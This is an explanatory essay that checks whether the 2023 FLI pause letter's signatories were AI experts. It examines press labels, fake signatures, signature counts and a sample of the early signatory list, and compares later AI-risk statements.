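# Were the 1,000 signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter "AI experts"?

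## The pause letter and how the first reports described its signatories

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. FLI, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, but the public first saw it on the evening of 28 March, US time. The letter listed about 1,100 names when the first news stories ran. Some of those stories described the signatories as 1,000 AI experts, and others called them tech leaders. The list included several of the best-known researchers in the field, but also many people who were neither researchers nor executives, and a few names that someone else had entered falsely.

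How reports describe the signatories matters because readers take a letter like this as evidence of what the AI field thinks. A call for a halt from a thousand AI experts is much stronger evidence of that than one from a thousand people of many occupations, including some AI experts.

### What FLI asked for, and how the letter came out

FLI wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers. If they did not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also lists longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, and liability for harm that AI causes. FLI did not ask for a stop to AI development in general. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple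 cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the letter does not define a model's "power". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), published a few days later, roughly defined it as the total computation that goes into a training run.

According to the same FAQ, FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused organisations and with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, who directs the Mila institute in Montreal, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley. The other signatories did not help write the letter and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

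The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not describe the signatories in the letter. The text uses "we", and the web page invites any reader to add a name. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March (Akhil, 2023) names Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and calls everyone else "other concerned individuals". In its FAQ, FLI wrote that "many of the world's leading AI scientists" had signed, which describes only part of the list. FLI had the most to gain from calling all the signatories AI experts, but it did not do so in any of these documents; the label came from the press.

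Reporters had little time to decide how to describe the signatories, because someone shared the letter on social media while FLI still meant to keep it under embargo. *Time* published Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023) at 04:01 UTC on Wednesday 29 March, a minute past midnight in New York. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that over 1,100 people had signed "as of Tuesday night". *Fortune* published Kahn's story at 6:34 that morning, Eastern time. Nobody could have looked up the careers of 1,100 people overnight, and Perrigo told readers that *Time* had not been able to verify every signature. Any description of the whole list was therefore a guess based on its most famous names.

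### Four ways of describing the list

Some reports called all of the more than 1,000 signatories experts. The Guardian's standfirst (the summary line under a headline, often written by an editor rather than the reporter) referred to "More than 1,000 artificial intelligence experts". The Independent wrote of "more than 1,000 experts". In the Philippines, Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* referred to "Over 1,000 tech experts" and gave Musk and Wozniak as examples. Of the three, only the Guardian specified expertise in AI. The Independent did not name a field, though most readers of a story about AI would assume it was AI, and "tech expert" is broad enough to include Wozniak.

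A few outlets came close to this. The News, a Pakistani paper, wrote of "hundreds of eminent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers", and La Verdad de Monagas (2023), a Venezuelan one, of "cientos de expertos mundiales" (hundreds of world experts). Both descriptions could be right even if several hundred signatories had no expertise, because both gave a figure below the full total, but a reader who did not know the total would be unlikely to notice this. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* (2023) opened with "More than 1,000 scientists, academics, authors and researchers". Musk and the politician Andrew Yang, whom it named a few lines later, do not obviously fit any of those categories.

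Other outlets, including Al Jazeera, described the signatories as tech leaders. The Daily Wire's *Musk, Wozniak, Other Tech Leaders Call For Six-Month Pause On AI Development* refers to "hundreds of other technology leaders" in its first sentence. This label fits Musk and Wozniak better than "AI experts" does, but it fits Bengio and Russell worse, and it does not fit the philosophers whom Daily Nous picked out from the list. The label is also odd given that FLI argues in the letter that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

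The most common wording in the headlines was some version of "Musk and experts", with no number. The French news agency AFP used it, as in Digital Journal's *Musk and experts call for halt in ‘giant AI experiments’*, where the first sentence mentions Musk and "a range of experts" and the next gives the total as "more than 1,000 people". BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* and Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) describe Musk as an expert, which "Musk and experts" strictly does not. The BBC kept its headline in the second version of the story, about two hours after the first, according to News Sniffer's record of changes to the article, *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*.

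There is a case for counting Musk as an AI expert. Kahn noted that Musk cofounded OpenAI and was its biggest early donor, and the BBC News story mentions that Tesla's self-driving functions rely on AI. This suggests that Musk knew the industry well, but not that he had done research or technical work on AI, which is what "AI expert" would ordinarily mean. Several experts did urge a pause, so "Experts urge a pause" is true whether or not the other thousand signatories were experts.

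Many reporters avoided calling all the signatories AI experts, either by using several labels or by using none. Quartz was the most exact, giving the total as "more than 1,100 people" and naming Musk and Wozniak as tech leaders and Russell and Bengio as AI experts. TechCrunch described the signatories as people "some of whom are AI experts". Capelouto's *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (2023), in Semafor, said that Musk and Wozniak had joined "hundreds of other people". Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) referred to "Dozens of scientists, experts and tech leaders", a cautious figure for a list of over a thousand. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), a news excerpt on the Washington think tank's site, went further than most by mentioning engineers from Meta and Google "along with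 some who aren't from the technology industry". Perrigo was looser at first, with "hundreds of the biggest names in tech", but then described the list as the names of more than 1,000 people.

### How "experts and executives" became "experts"

Most of the journalists who wrote these stories knew that the list of signatories was mixed, and their opening sentences show it, but the headlines tended to leave this out.

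The Guardian's opening sentence described the signatories as "experts, researchers and backers". That was already generous, but "backers" at least covers people who support or fund AI without working on it. About four hours after the first version of the story appeared, the Guardian changed the standfirst to mention only experts, but kept the number at more than 1,000. The revised standfirst therefore described the signatories more narrowly than the opening sentence directly beneath it.

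The Reuters story shows the process better, because many outlets printed it under their own headlines. Its reporters, Jyoti Narayan and Krystal Hu, began with "Elon Musk and a group of artificial intelligence experts and industry executives". In their second sentence, they wrote that more than a thousand "people" had signed. Both statements are accurate. The reporters applied the number to all the signatories and did not say how many were experts or executives.

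BusinessWorld's *Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4*, an early version, already omits the executives from its headline. Arise TV's *Musk, Experts Urge Pause on AI Systems, Citing ‘Risks to Society’*, which carries a longer text, omits them too. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ also removed Musk from its headline, *Experts urge pause on training powerful AI systems* (2023). All three still mention the executives in the first sentence, which gives the full description.

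TechCentral, a South African site, cut more of the description. Its headline, "Musk, other experts urge pause on AI development", described Musk as an expert. Its standfirst repeated Reuters's first sentence almost word for word but left out "and industry executives". Someone who read only the headline and standfirst would have thought that the letter came only from AI experts.

The Star's *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) is apparently a later version of the Reuters story. Its headline replaces "experts" with "others", but its opening sentence still mentions both the experts and the executives.

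The Blaze's *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes* comes close to making the strict claim when it refers to "More than 1,000 industry experts and executives, including Musk". The Blaze probably worked from Reuters, since both use a detail about FLI's funding from the European Union's transparency register. Its nouns match those in Reuters's first sentence and its number matches the second, but together they describe the whole list as experts and executives, which Reuters had not done. Dropping the executives, as several headline writers had already done, would turn this into a claim that all the signatories were experts. Each change looks harmless, and the claim could have arisen without any of the writers believing, or even considering, that it was true.

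Stories that did not come from Reuters went the same way:

- The Week's *Experts call for AI pause over risk to humanity* opens with "Tech leaders and experts", and only the experts reached the headline.
- The German broadcaster's story, DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), begins with "Several leaders in the field of cutting-edge technology", so there the headline writer replaced leaders with experts.
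- AllSides' *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the opening of Wired's story, which has AI experts, "tech entrepreneurs, and scientists". Wired's headline reduced them all to doyens of tech.

Headline writers described the signatories differently, even for identical text. WGBH (2023), a public broadcaster in Boston, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) published the same article on 29 March. WGBH's headline attributed the letter to "Tech leaders", while the Inquirer's attributed it to "Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists".

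Headline writers could fairly call the signatories "experts" when they gave no number. A headline has room for one noun, "experts" is short, and the word was true of the signatories whose opinion on AI carried the most weight. Gülen's (2023) headline for the technology site Dataconomy, *AI experts call for pause in development of advanced systems*, gave no number and was correct, because AI experts were calling for a pause. Adding the number makes the description inaccurate, because "more than 1,000 AI experts" is a claim about every person on the list.

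Descriptions of the signatories could also become broader over time. In March, Kahn wrote that Musk and Wozniak were "among the prominent technologists and artificial intelligence researchers" who signed, and separately gave the total as more than 1,100 signatories. By July the magazine had combined the two statements, and Fortune (2023) described the letter as the work of "1,100 prominent technologists and A.I. researchers", a label that also covered signatories such as the founder of a payments company and a professor of philosophy.

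Among some thirty early reports, three described the full number of signatories simply as "experts": the Guardian, the Independent and Inquirer Technology. Only the Guardian said "AI experts". Eleven had "experts" in the headline without a number, and four of those were printings of the same Reuters story. The rest used "tech leaders", a mixture of nouns, or simply "people". The thirty reports are not a random sample of the world's press, and nearly all are in English, so the proportions are rough, but they still show that describing all the signatories as experts was uncommon. A reader who remembers "1,000 AI experts" from March 2023 either saw one of a few outlets or combined a headline with a number further down the page.

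## Checking which signatures were real and how many there were

Most of the famous people listed as signatories had really signed the letter. At least five names were false, all belonging to people famous enough for someone to notice. It is harder to say how many lesser-known names were false, because FLI checked some signatures much more closely than others and does not appear to have published how many it removed.

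### How false names got onto the list

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected signatures through an open form on the letter's web page, and at first the page displayed names before FLI had checked them. The letter leaked before its embargo ended, so people FLI hadn't invited could also find the form and fill it in. FLI wrote in its FAQ that some names were "incorrectly and maliciously added" before it was ready to publish widely.

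Readers noticed the problem within hours. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about risks from AI. On 29 March one commenter complained that the signatures were unverified, but added that the page now asked for email validation. Another wondered whether the broken embargo had caught FLI unprepared, and FLI gave roughly that explanation two days later. Email validation is a weak check on identity because it shows only that whoever filled in the form can open a particular inbox. A prankster with a spare email address could still sign as someone else.

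### The five known false names

The first two were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that both names were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's was the more surprising, since he would have been asking his own company to stop training its next model. Perrigo also reported that Altman's name "briefly appeared then disappeared". Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president and board secretary, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out.

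The tighter vetting did not work immediately. Altman's name came back after the embargo ended, while the letter was spreading on Twitter. Then the name of the American rapper Ja Rule appeared at the top of the list. Gorrell thought this was a prank based on a routine by the comedian Dave Chappelle.

Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports two more fake signatures, those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. A few days later, Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* repeated the Guardian's explanation that FLI had probably not verified identities well enough before releasing the letter.

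The evidence that the signatures were fake is stronger for some of the five than for others. FLI admitted that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake, and LeCun denied signing. For Xi and Ja Rule, the only evidence is the judgement of the journalists who saw the names, though it would be strange if either had signed.

Of the five false names, LeCun's matters most for the "AI experts" label. He was the only AI researcher among them, and he had shared a Turing Award with Bengio, who did sign. Anyone who saw both names would have thought the field's most senior people agreed about a pause more than they did. The other four names made the list less credible, but hardly anyone would have counted Xi or Ja Rule as an AI expert.

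Five false signatures is a minimum. Pranksters prefer famous names and journalists notice them, but a false entry for an unknown software engineer could stay on the list indefinitely. Gorrell wrote that several people who worked in AI privately called the list "basically impossible to vet" and did not trust any of it. Distrusting the whole list goes too far, because many signatories confirmed their own signatures, but the worry about the less famous names was reasonable.

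Ken Holstein, an assistant professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, really signed the letter but asked FLI to remove his name a day later. According to Wired's story on the letter, he withdrew as scientists began to debate which demands would be best at that moment, though he told Wired that he worried about a "move fast and break things" phase in AI. Counting his signature as fake would exaggerate the failure of FLI's vetting, but it would also be wrong to count him as a supporter of the letter as FLI wrote it.

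### What FLI verified

After the false names appeared, FLI stopped displaying new signatures but kept collecting them. Gorrell copied the notice FLI put above the list, which then had just over 1,100 names. FLI cited "high demand" and said its vetting needed time to catch up. It also said it had "independently and directly verified" every signature near the top of the list.

FLI was already treating some names differently from the rest. WGBH's story of 29 March refers to "confirmed signatories", including Bengio. The next morning, *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) reported that new signatures were still being vetted. The total had passed 1,300 by then, so FLI was presumably adding names as it cleared them.

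FLI's assurance about the top of the list was useful because the names of Altman, Gates and Ja Rule had appeared there. However, FLI did not say where the top ended. Readers could safely assume that it included Bengio and Musk, but they could not tell whether it included the fiftieth name or the five-hundredth. FLI did not vouch for the names further down in the same way, but that does not imply they were false.

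FLI told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that all signatories had been "independently verified through direct communication". Vice put the number of signatories at more than 30,000 in the same story, and FLI could hardly have contacted that many people in a few days. FLI probably meant the prominent names, or at most the ones on display. It is safer to rely on FLI's FAQ, dated 31 March, which claimed only that the signatories "on top of the list are genuine".

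Evidence that does not depend on FLI's vetting also supports many of the best-known signatures, and it is very unlikely that any of these was false. Gorrell noted that the Reuters reporter Krystal Hu had confirmed the signatures of Musk and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of the AI company Stability AI. Bengio defended the letter at a press conference that week, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told Perrigo why he had signed. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) carried statements from eight prominent signatories, including Russell, Wozniak and Harari.

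In its current notice, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls a signature "verified" if it has been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared online that they signed. Every other signature it publishes must still pass email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. These checks are much stricter than those of 28 March 2023. However, the notice is undated and refers only to "the letter", which could mean any of FLI's letters. It may well cover the pause letter, but it is not evidence that FLI did all this for the first 1,100 names.

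None of the checks that FLI described then or describes now verifies anyone's occupation, so a verified list confirms that the signatories are real people but not that they are experts. Someone could sign under their real name, pass every check and still exaggerate their job. The more careful reporters allowed for this. Mathews mentioned "a handful of people who said they hailed from Google and Microsoft", and Wired wrote that the signatories "seemingly" included employees of both companies.

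### How many people signed

The published totals range from about 1,100 to more than 50,000 and do not rise steadily. Most of the confusion comes from the use of two different counts. The displayed count is the number of signatures shown on the letter's page at a given time. The number of collected signatures includes every name submitted through the form, whether or not FLI had checked it. The two counts differed widely while FLI was holding names back.

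The early news stories used the displayed count, which rose from Kahn's 1,100 to more than 1,800 two days later in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. But in its newsletter of 31 March, FLI wrote that over 30,000 people had signed. Later that year, a paper from MIT put the number at over 50,000, while Wired gave nearly 35,000. The most recent figures come from two pages on FLI's website, the letter's page and *FLI Open Letters*, which lists all its letters with their totals.

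| Date | Signatures | Given by | Probable basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Kahn | displayed |
| 30 March 2023 | more than 1,300 | Mathews | displayed |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters | displayed |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil | collected |
| First week | more than 30,000 | Vice | collected |
| Mid-2023 | over 50,000 | MIT paper | collected |
| Later in 2023 | nearly 35,000 | Wired | displayed |
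| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Future of Life Institute | displayed |
| 30 May 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | displayed |
| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | displayed |

The difference between signatures received and signatures displayed explains the largest jump well. Vice's figure is far higher than the 1,800 that Reuters gave in the same week, but it matches FLI's newsletter, and FLI had said that it was collecting signatures without showing them. If both numbers are right, the page displayed only about 6% of the names FLI had received. FLI's FAQ supports this explanation, because the CEOs and professors it counted already totaled far more than 1,800.

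The dates are a little uncertain. The newsletter after Akhil's is also dated 31 March but covers events from well into April, so FLI may not have reached 30,000 on exactly that day. Vice's story supports an early date, since it refers to the letter's publication "on Tuesday" and a press conference "on Wednesday", which suggests it was written that week.

The figure of 50,000 is less certain. It could also be a count of collected signatures, in which case about 15,000 of the submitted names never appeared on the page. Some of those would be duplicates or spam, but others would belong to real people who never clicked the link in a confirmation email. FLI did not keep using the higher number. Its September 2023 statement gave "more than 30,000", and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) repeated that figure on the first anniversary.

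FLI's descriptions of the signatories changed more than its total did. Its March newsletter had described some of them as "other concerned individuals", but by September FLI was calling everyone on the list "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders", which was as generous as most of the press coverage had been. Aguirre went back to "individuals" and said, accurately, that they included leading AI experts.

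The reports that described "more than 1,000" experts were about the names on display on 28 and 29 March 2023, so the tens of thousands who signed later don't affect whether that description was right. The five known fakes barely affect it either. Even if all five had been on the list at once, they would have made up less than half a percent of 1,100 names. It would take hundreds of undetected fakes to change the proportion of AI experts very much.

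Between 23 February and 30 May 2026 the displayed count fell by 1,895, or nearly 6%, and FLI does not appear to have explained why. FLI probably removed a batch of duplicates or doubtful entries, or changed how its website counts signatures. People can ask to have their names removed, as Holstein did, and the letter's page gives an address for anyone who thinks FLI added them by mistake, but about twenty people a day would have had to withdraw, three years after signing, to explain the drop. The total was still 31,810 on 3 August, the latest date with a known figure, even though the form was still open, which also suggests a single correction rather than a steady loss of support.

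## Checking how many signatories were AI experts

If an "AI expert" is someone whose research or technical work is on AI, about one in eight of the entries sampled from an early copy of the signatory list clearly qualify, and about a third do on a generous reading.

### Three definitions

The strictest definition covers only people who publish AI research. It is easy to apply because papers are public, but it leaves out engineers who build AI systems without publishing. A wider definition includes everyone who does technical work on AI.

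The loosest definition covers anyone prominent in technology. Reports that called Musk or Wozniak an expert relied on something like this. It includes the cofounder of Pinterest, who signed, but excludes most of the doctoral students in AI who signed, because hardly anyone has heard of them. Using this definition therefore changes which signatories count as experts, as well as how many.

In April 2025, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center published a survey titled *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It defines AI experts as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI, and who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the main venues for machine learning research, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. In Pew's *Q&A* on the survey, senior researcher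 Brian Kennedy explained that the definition included expertise in the business uses, social impacts and ethics of AI.

Unlike "technical work on AI", Pew's definition would include a lawyer who spoke about AI regulation at one of the conferences and exclude an engineer who had never presented or published. It would also exclude Bengio, because he works in Montreal. Pew left out people abroad so that it could compare the experts with the American public, not because it doubted their expertise.

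Pew found no ready-made list of AI experts, so to apply the definition its researchers collected 8,377 names from conference proceedings and speaker lists and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. They asked everyone who responded whether their work related to AI and whether they lived in the United States, and turned away 29 people who failed or skipped these questions. The final sample was 1,013 experts. Reporters writing about the pause letter had no such list, but they could have stated a definition or avoided the label "AI experts".

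Even some well-known signatories count as AI experts under one definition but not another. The table also includes the electrician and the esthetician whom TechCrunch noticed on the list.

| Signatory | Publishes AI research | Does technical work on AI | Prominent in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | yes |
| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | yes |
| Gary Marcus | yes | yes | yes |
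| Emad Mostaque | no | arguable | yes |
| Elon Musk | no | no | yes |
| Steve Wozniak | no | no | yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | no | no | yes |
| Yuval Noah Harari | no | no | no |
| Andrew Yang | no | no | no |
| The electrician | no | no | no |
| The esthetician | no | no | no |

Three of the eleven publish AI research, three or four do technical work on AI, and seven are prominent in technology. TechCrunch picked out two of the eleven because they were unexpected, and most of the others are famous, so we can't draw conclusions about the whole list from these numbers.

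A few of the classifications are open to dispute. Marcus trained as a psychologist, but he has published on neural networks and their limits, and he signed as an "AI researcher". Mostaque ran a company that trains AI models, which is close to technical work but may not count as it. Tallinn, a programmer who cofounded Skype and later FLI, has long been concerned with the risks of AI, but he is best known for other software. Harari and Yang both talk about AI in public, and Pew's definition could include either of them if he had spoken at a qualifying conference. The stated occupations of the electrician and the esthetician don't suggest expertise in AI, though both may know a great deal about it.

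### A sample of the early list

A blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter*, reproduces an early version of the list with each person's stated job and affiliation. It has 1,377 numbered entries, so it probably dates from about 30 March 2023, when the total had just passed 1,300. It repeats some names and is not FLI's own archive, but it is close enough to the list the first reporters saw to check their claims against.

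The most prominent names come first, so anyone who judged the list by its first page would overestimate the share of experts. Taking every 25th entry, from number 25 to number 1,375, avoids this and gives a sample of 55. The counts below use only the information in each entry.

| What the entry shows | Entries |
|---|---|
| Research or technical work on AI | 7 |
| Other work on AI, such as policy | 2 |
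| Academic or researcher, in computing or an unstated field | 8 |
| Software, IT or another technology job | 15 |
| Another occupation or field | 19 |
| No occupation given | 4 |

The seven clear AI experts, 13% of the sample, are a research scientist at DeepMind, two professors, a lecturer in natural language processing, a doctoral student in AI, a machine learning engineer and a manager in an alignment research group (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Pew's broader definition might also include a research fellow at the Center for the Governance of AI and a coauthor of the *State of AI Report*, which would bring the share to 16%.

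The largest group has no visible connection to AI or computing. It includes a chemical engineer, an astronomer, a retired mathematician, a psychologist, an artist and someone who works in sales. The next largest group is mostly software developers and IT staff. "Tech workers" would describe them well, but writing software does not by itself make someone an expert on AI.

If the 55 entries were a random sample, the true share of clear AI experts could plausibly be between about 6% and 24%. The way people described themselves is probably a larger source of error than chance, and it leads to both overcounting and undercounting experts.

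Many experts signed without mentioning AI. Andrew Barto signed as a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, listing two fellowships but no field. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued for a separate statement two months after the letter, identifies him as an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. Phillip Isola signed as an associate professor at MIT. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper based on interviews with early signatories, he studies computer vision, machine learning and AI and once spent a year at OpenAI.

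The titles people signed with can also overstate their expertise. Alessandro Perilli signed as an "AI Researcher", but Struckman and Kupiec describe him as a former technology executive who writes a newsletter about AI's effect on jobs. That background counts as relevant expertise by Pew's standard, though few people would call it AI research.

To allow for experts who did not mention AI, one can count as AI experts all eight academics and researchers in computing or an unstated field and all four people who gave no occupation. This is certainly too generous, but it brings the total to only 19 of 55, or 35%. The sample suggests that the whole copy has about 175 clear AI experts, or perhaps 475 on the generous count. Some of the software engineers may also have worked on AI without saying so, but even starting from the generous count, nearly all of them would have to be AI experts for experts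 to make up much more than half of the list.

### FLI's count of CEOs and professors

The Future of Life Institute seems to have published occupational figures only in its FAQ, where it wrote that over 1,800 CEOs and over 1,500 professors had signed. Either figure is easy to misuse as a count of experts.

FLI says it will keep updating the page, which is dated 31 March 2023, so the figures may be from a later date. FLI does not explain how it counted, but it presumably relied on the titles that people typed into the form.

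The professors come from many fields, and those in the early copy include professors of chemistry, astronomy, immunobiology, linguistics and law. Of the eight professors in the sample of 55, not counting one adjunct, only two gave any sign of working on AI. The CEOs are also a mixed group, since anyone who runs a company of any size can use the title. The early copy includes the chief executives of Stability AI and Getty Images, but also those of a shared-housing company and an Antarctic science foundation.

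Roughly one signatory in twenty was a professor. The 2023 figure of 1,500 professors is about 5% of the more than 30,000 signatures the Future of Life Institute reported that September, and 4.7% of the 31,810 on its page for the letter in 2026.

The 5% figure counts professors, so it doesn't show what share of the signatories were AI experts. The true share could be lower, because most of the professors probably worked on something else, or higher, because the figure leaves out doctoral students, engineers and company researchers. The figure also doesn't apply to the first 1,000 signatories. Professors made up 15% of the sample from the early copy, about three times their share of the final list, which suggests that the early signatories were a different kind of group.

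### The best case for the label

The early list was different because FLI had chosen most of the first signatories, often for their knowledge of AI. Struckman and Kupiec report that FLI personally approached top researchers and people in the AI industry weeks before publication, and collected signatures from hundreds of them. The general public could sign only once the form became known.

The order of the early copy fits this account. Five of the first eight entries in the sample, which cover the top 200 places, are clear AI experts, compared with two of the remaining 47. About half of the first 50 entries on the copy itself show research or technical work on AI. They include John Hopfield, who invented a kind of neural network, Peter Stone, who chaired a long-running study of AI's future, and the head of Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Several more of the 50 ran AI companies,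 AI institutes or groups working on AI policy. A reporter who read the top of the page on the evening of 28 March would have seen a list on which AI experts were the largest single group.

Struckman and Kupiec call the early signatories experts, but they use the word broadly. The 21 signatories they interviewed included chief executives and law professors, and the people they quote include a professor of psychiatry who works on neuroethics and a software developer at a biomedical institute. Many of these people could count as experts under a definition like Pew's, because someone can be an expert in the ethics, law or business of AI.

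This makes "AI experts" a reasonable description of the people FLI recruited, or at least of a large part of them, but it doesn't support "more than 1,000 AI experts". FLI approached only hundreds of people, some of whom were executives or public figures, and uninvited people had also signed through the open form. The first 1,000 entries on the early copy include the electrician (number 905) and the esthetician (number 929).

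### Lists that are easier to check

The letter was hard to describe accurately, partly because FLI published a single list of signatories without separating the experts from everyone else. Two later statements, with different organisers, were easier to describe.

The first, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. The center put nearly every signatory into one of two groups, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so a reporter could count the experts. Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, are in the first group, and Mostaque and Tallinn are in the second. A shortened version of the list has 50 names, 29 of them AI scientists.

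The Center for AI Safety's labels are open to dispute. It counts Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis as AI scientists but not Sam Altman. All three run AI companies, but the distinction makes sense because Amodei and Hassabis were researchers first. It is harder to see why it counts a director of marketing science at Meta but not the chief technology officer of OpenAI. Still, readers can see each label and adjust the count if they disagree, which they could not do with the pause letter.

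The Center for AI Safety had sorted its signatories carefully, but its press release for the statement has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn". The text also mentions philosophers, economists, climate scientists and others. Newspapers had simplified the pause letter's list of signatories in much the same way.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, avoided the problem by accepting signatures only from employees of frontier AI companies, the ones developing the most advanced models. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

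Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. For nearly a quarter of the list, readers know only the employer and have to trust that the organisers checked it. In this respect the list is harder to verify than the pause letter, where almost everyone gave a name.

Working for an AI company also doesn't make someone an AI expert. The signatories include chief scientists and well-known researchers, but also a recruiter, an account executive, a content producer and a labour economist. The share of AI experts is surely much higher than on the pause letter, because so many signatories are researchers or engineers at companies that build AI. But it would still be wrong to call all 1,134 signatories AI experts, for the same reason it was wrong to describe the pause letter's 1,000 signatories that way in 2023.

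The 2026 list also shows how much the pause letter's entries could leave out. János Kramár gave no occupation on the early copy of the 2023 list, but the same name appears on *Pacing the Frontier* with the title of senior research engineer at Google.

Reporters mostly described the 2026 signatories as employees of AI companies, the one thing they all had in common. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote of "employees at the world's leading AI labs, including senior executives". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave the exact number and called them employees in the text. The number kept rising, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324 employees.

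The looser descriptions again appeared mostly in headlines and opening lines. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* calls all the employees developers in its headline, but the recruiter and the account executive were not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) opens with "America's AI architects" before giving the number of employees. "AI insiders" is vaguer, but it accurately describes both a recruiter at Anthropic and a chief scientist. None of these four reports called the signatories AI experts, and all four gave the number as a count of "employees", which is accurate for everyone on the list.

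## Checking what the experts who signed agreed with

Some of the experts who signed, including Bengio, wanted a pause. Others doubted that a six-month pause was possible or even desirable, but signed because they thought companies were developing AI too fast. AI experts in general did not agree with the call for a pause, and several prominent researchers attacked the letter within days, including some whose work FLI had cited in it. A reader who hears that 1,000 AI experts called for a pause will probably assume that those experts wanted one and that AI experts in general agreed with them.

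### What the signatories wanted

The best evidence on this comes from a paper Struckman and Kupiec wrote for an MIT course in spring 2023. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest presumably through online forms.

Almost none of the experts who signed had much hope of a six-month pause when they did so. Perilli, the newsletter writer, doubted that any signatory had expected one. More than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, where FLI asks about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

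Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director of an AI institute at Northeastern University, also signed, though he thought both the request for a pause and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed anyway, mostly to get the attention of the public or regulators. Vardi saw the letter as the first public statement by many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Peter Reiner, the professor of psychiatry, thought the letter helped cautious companies justify their caution. Baeza-Yates signed because the famous main signatories were likely to attract public attention.

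However, people can want a pause without expecting one, and Struckman and Kupiec report that many interviewees sincerely supported the call. Reiner thought a pause would be "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel, who trains software engineers, went further than FLI in thinking that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, the most eminent AI researcher on the list, also argued for the pause itself. According to Vice, he told reporters that governments and other bodies needed the six months to understand and audit AI systems.

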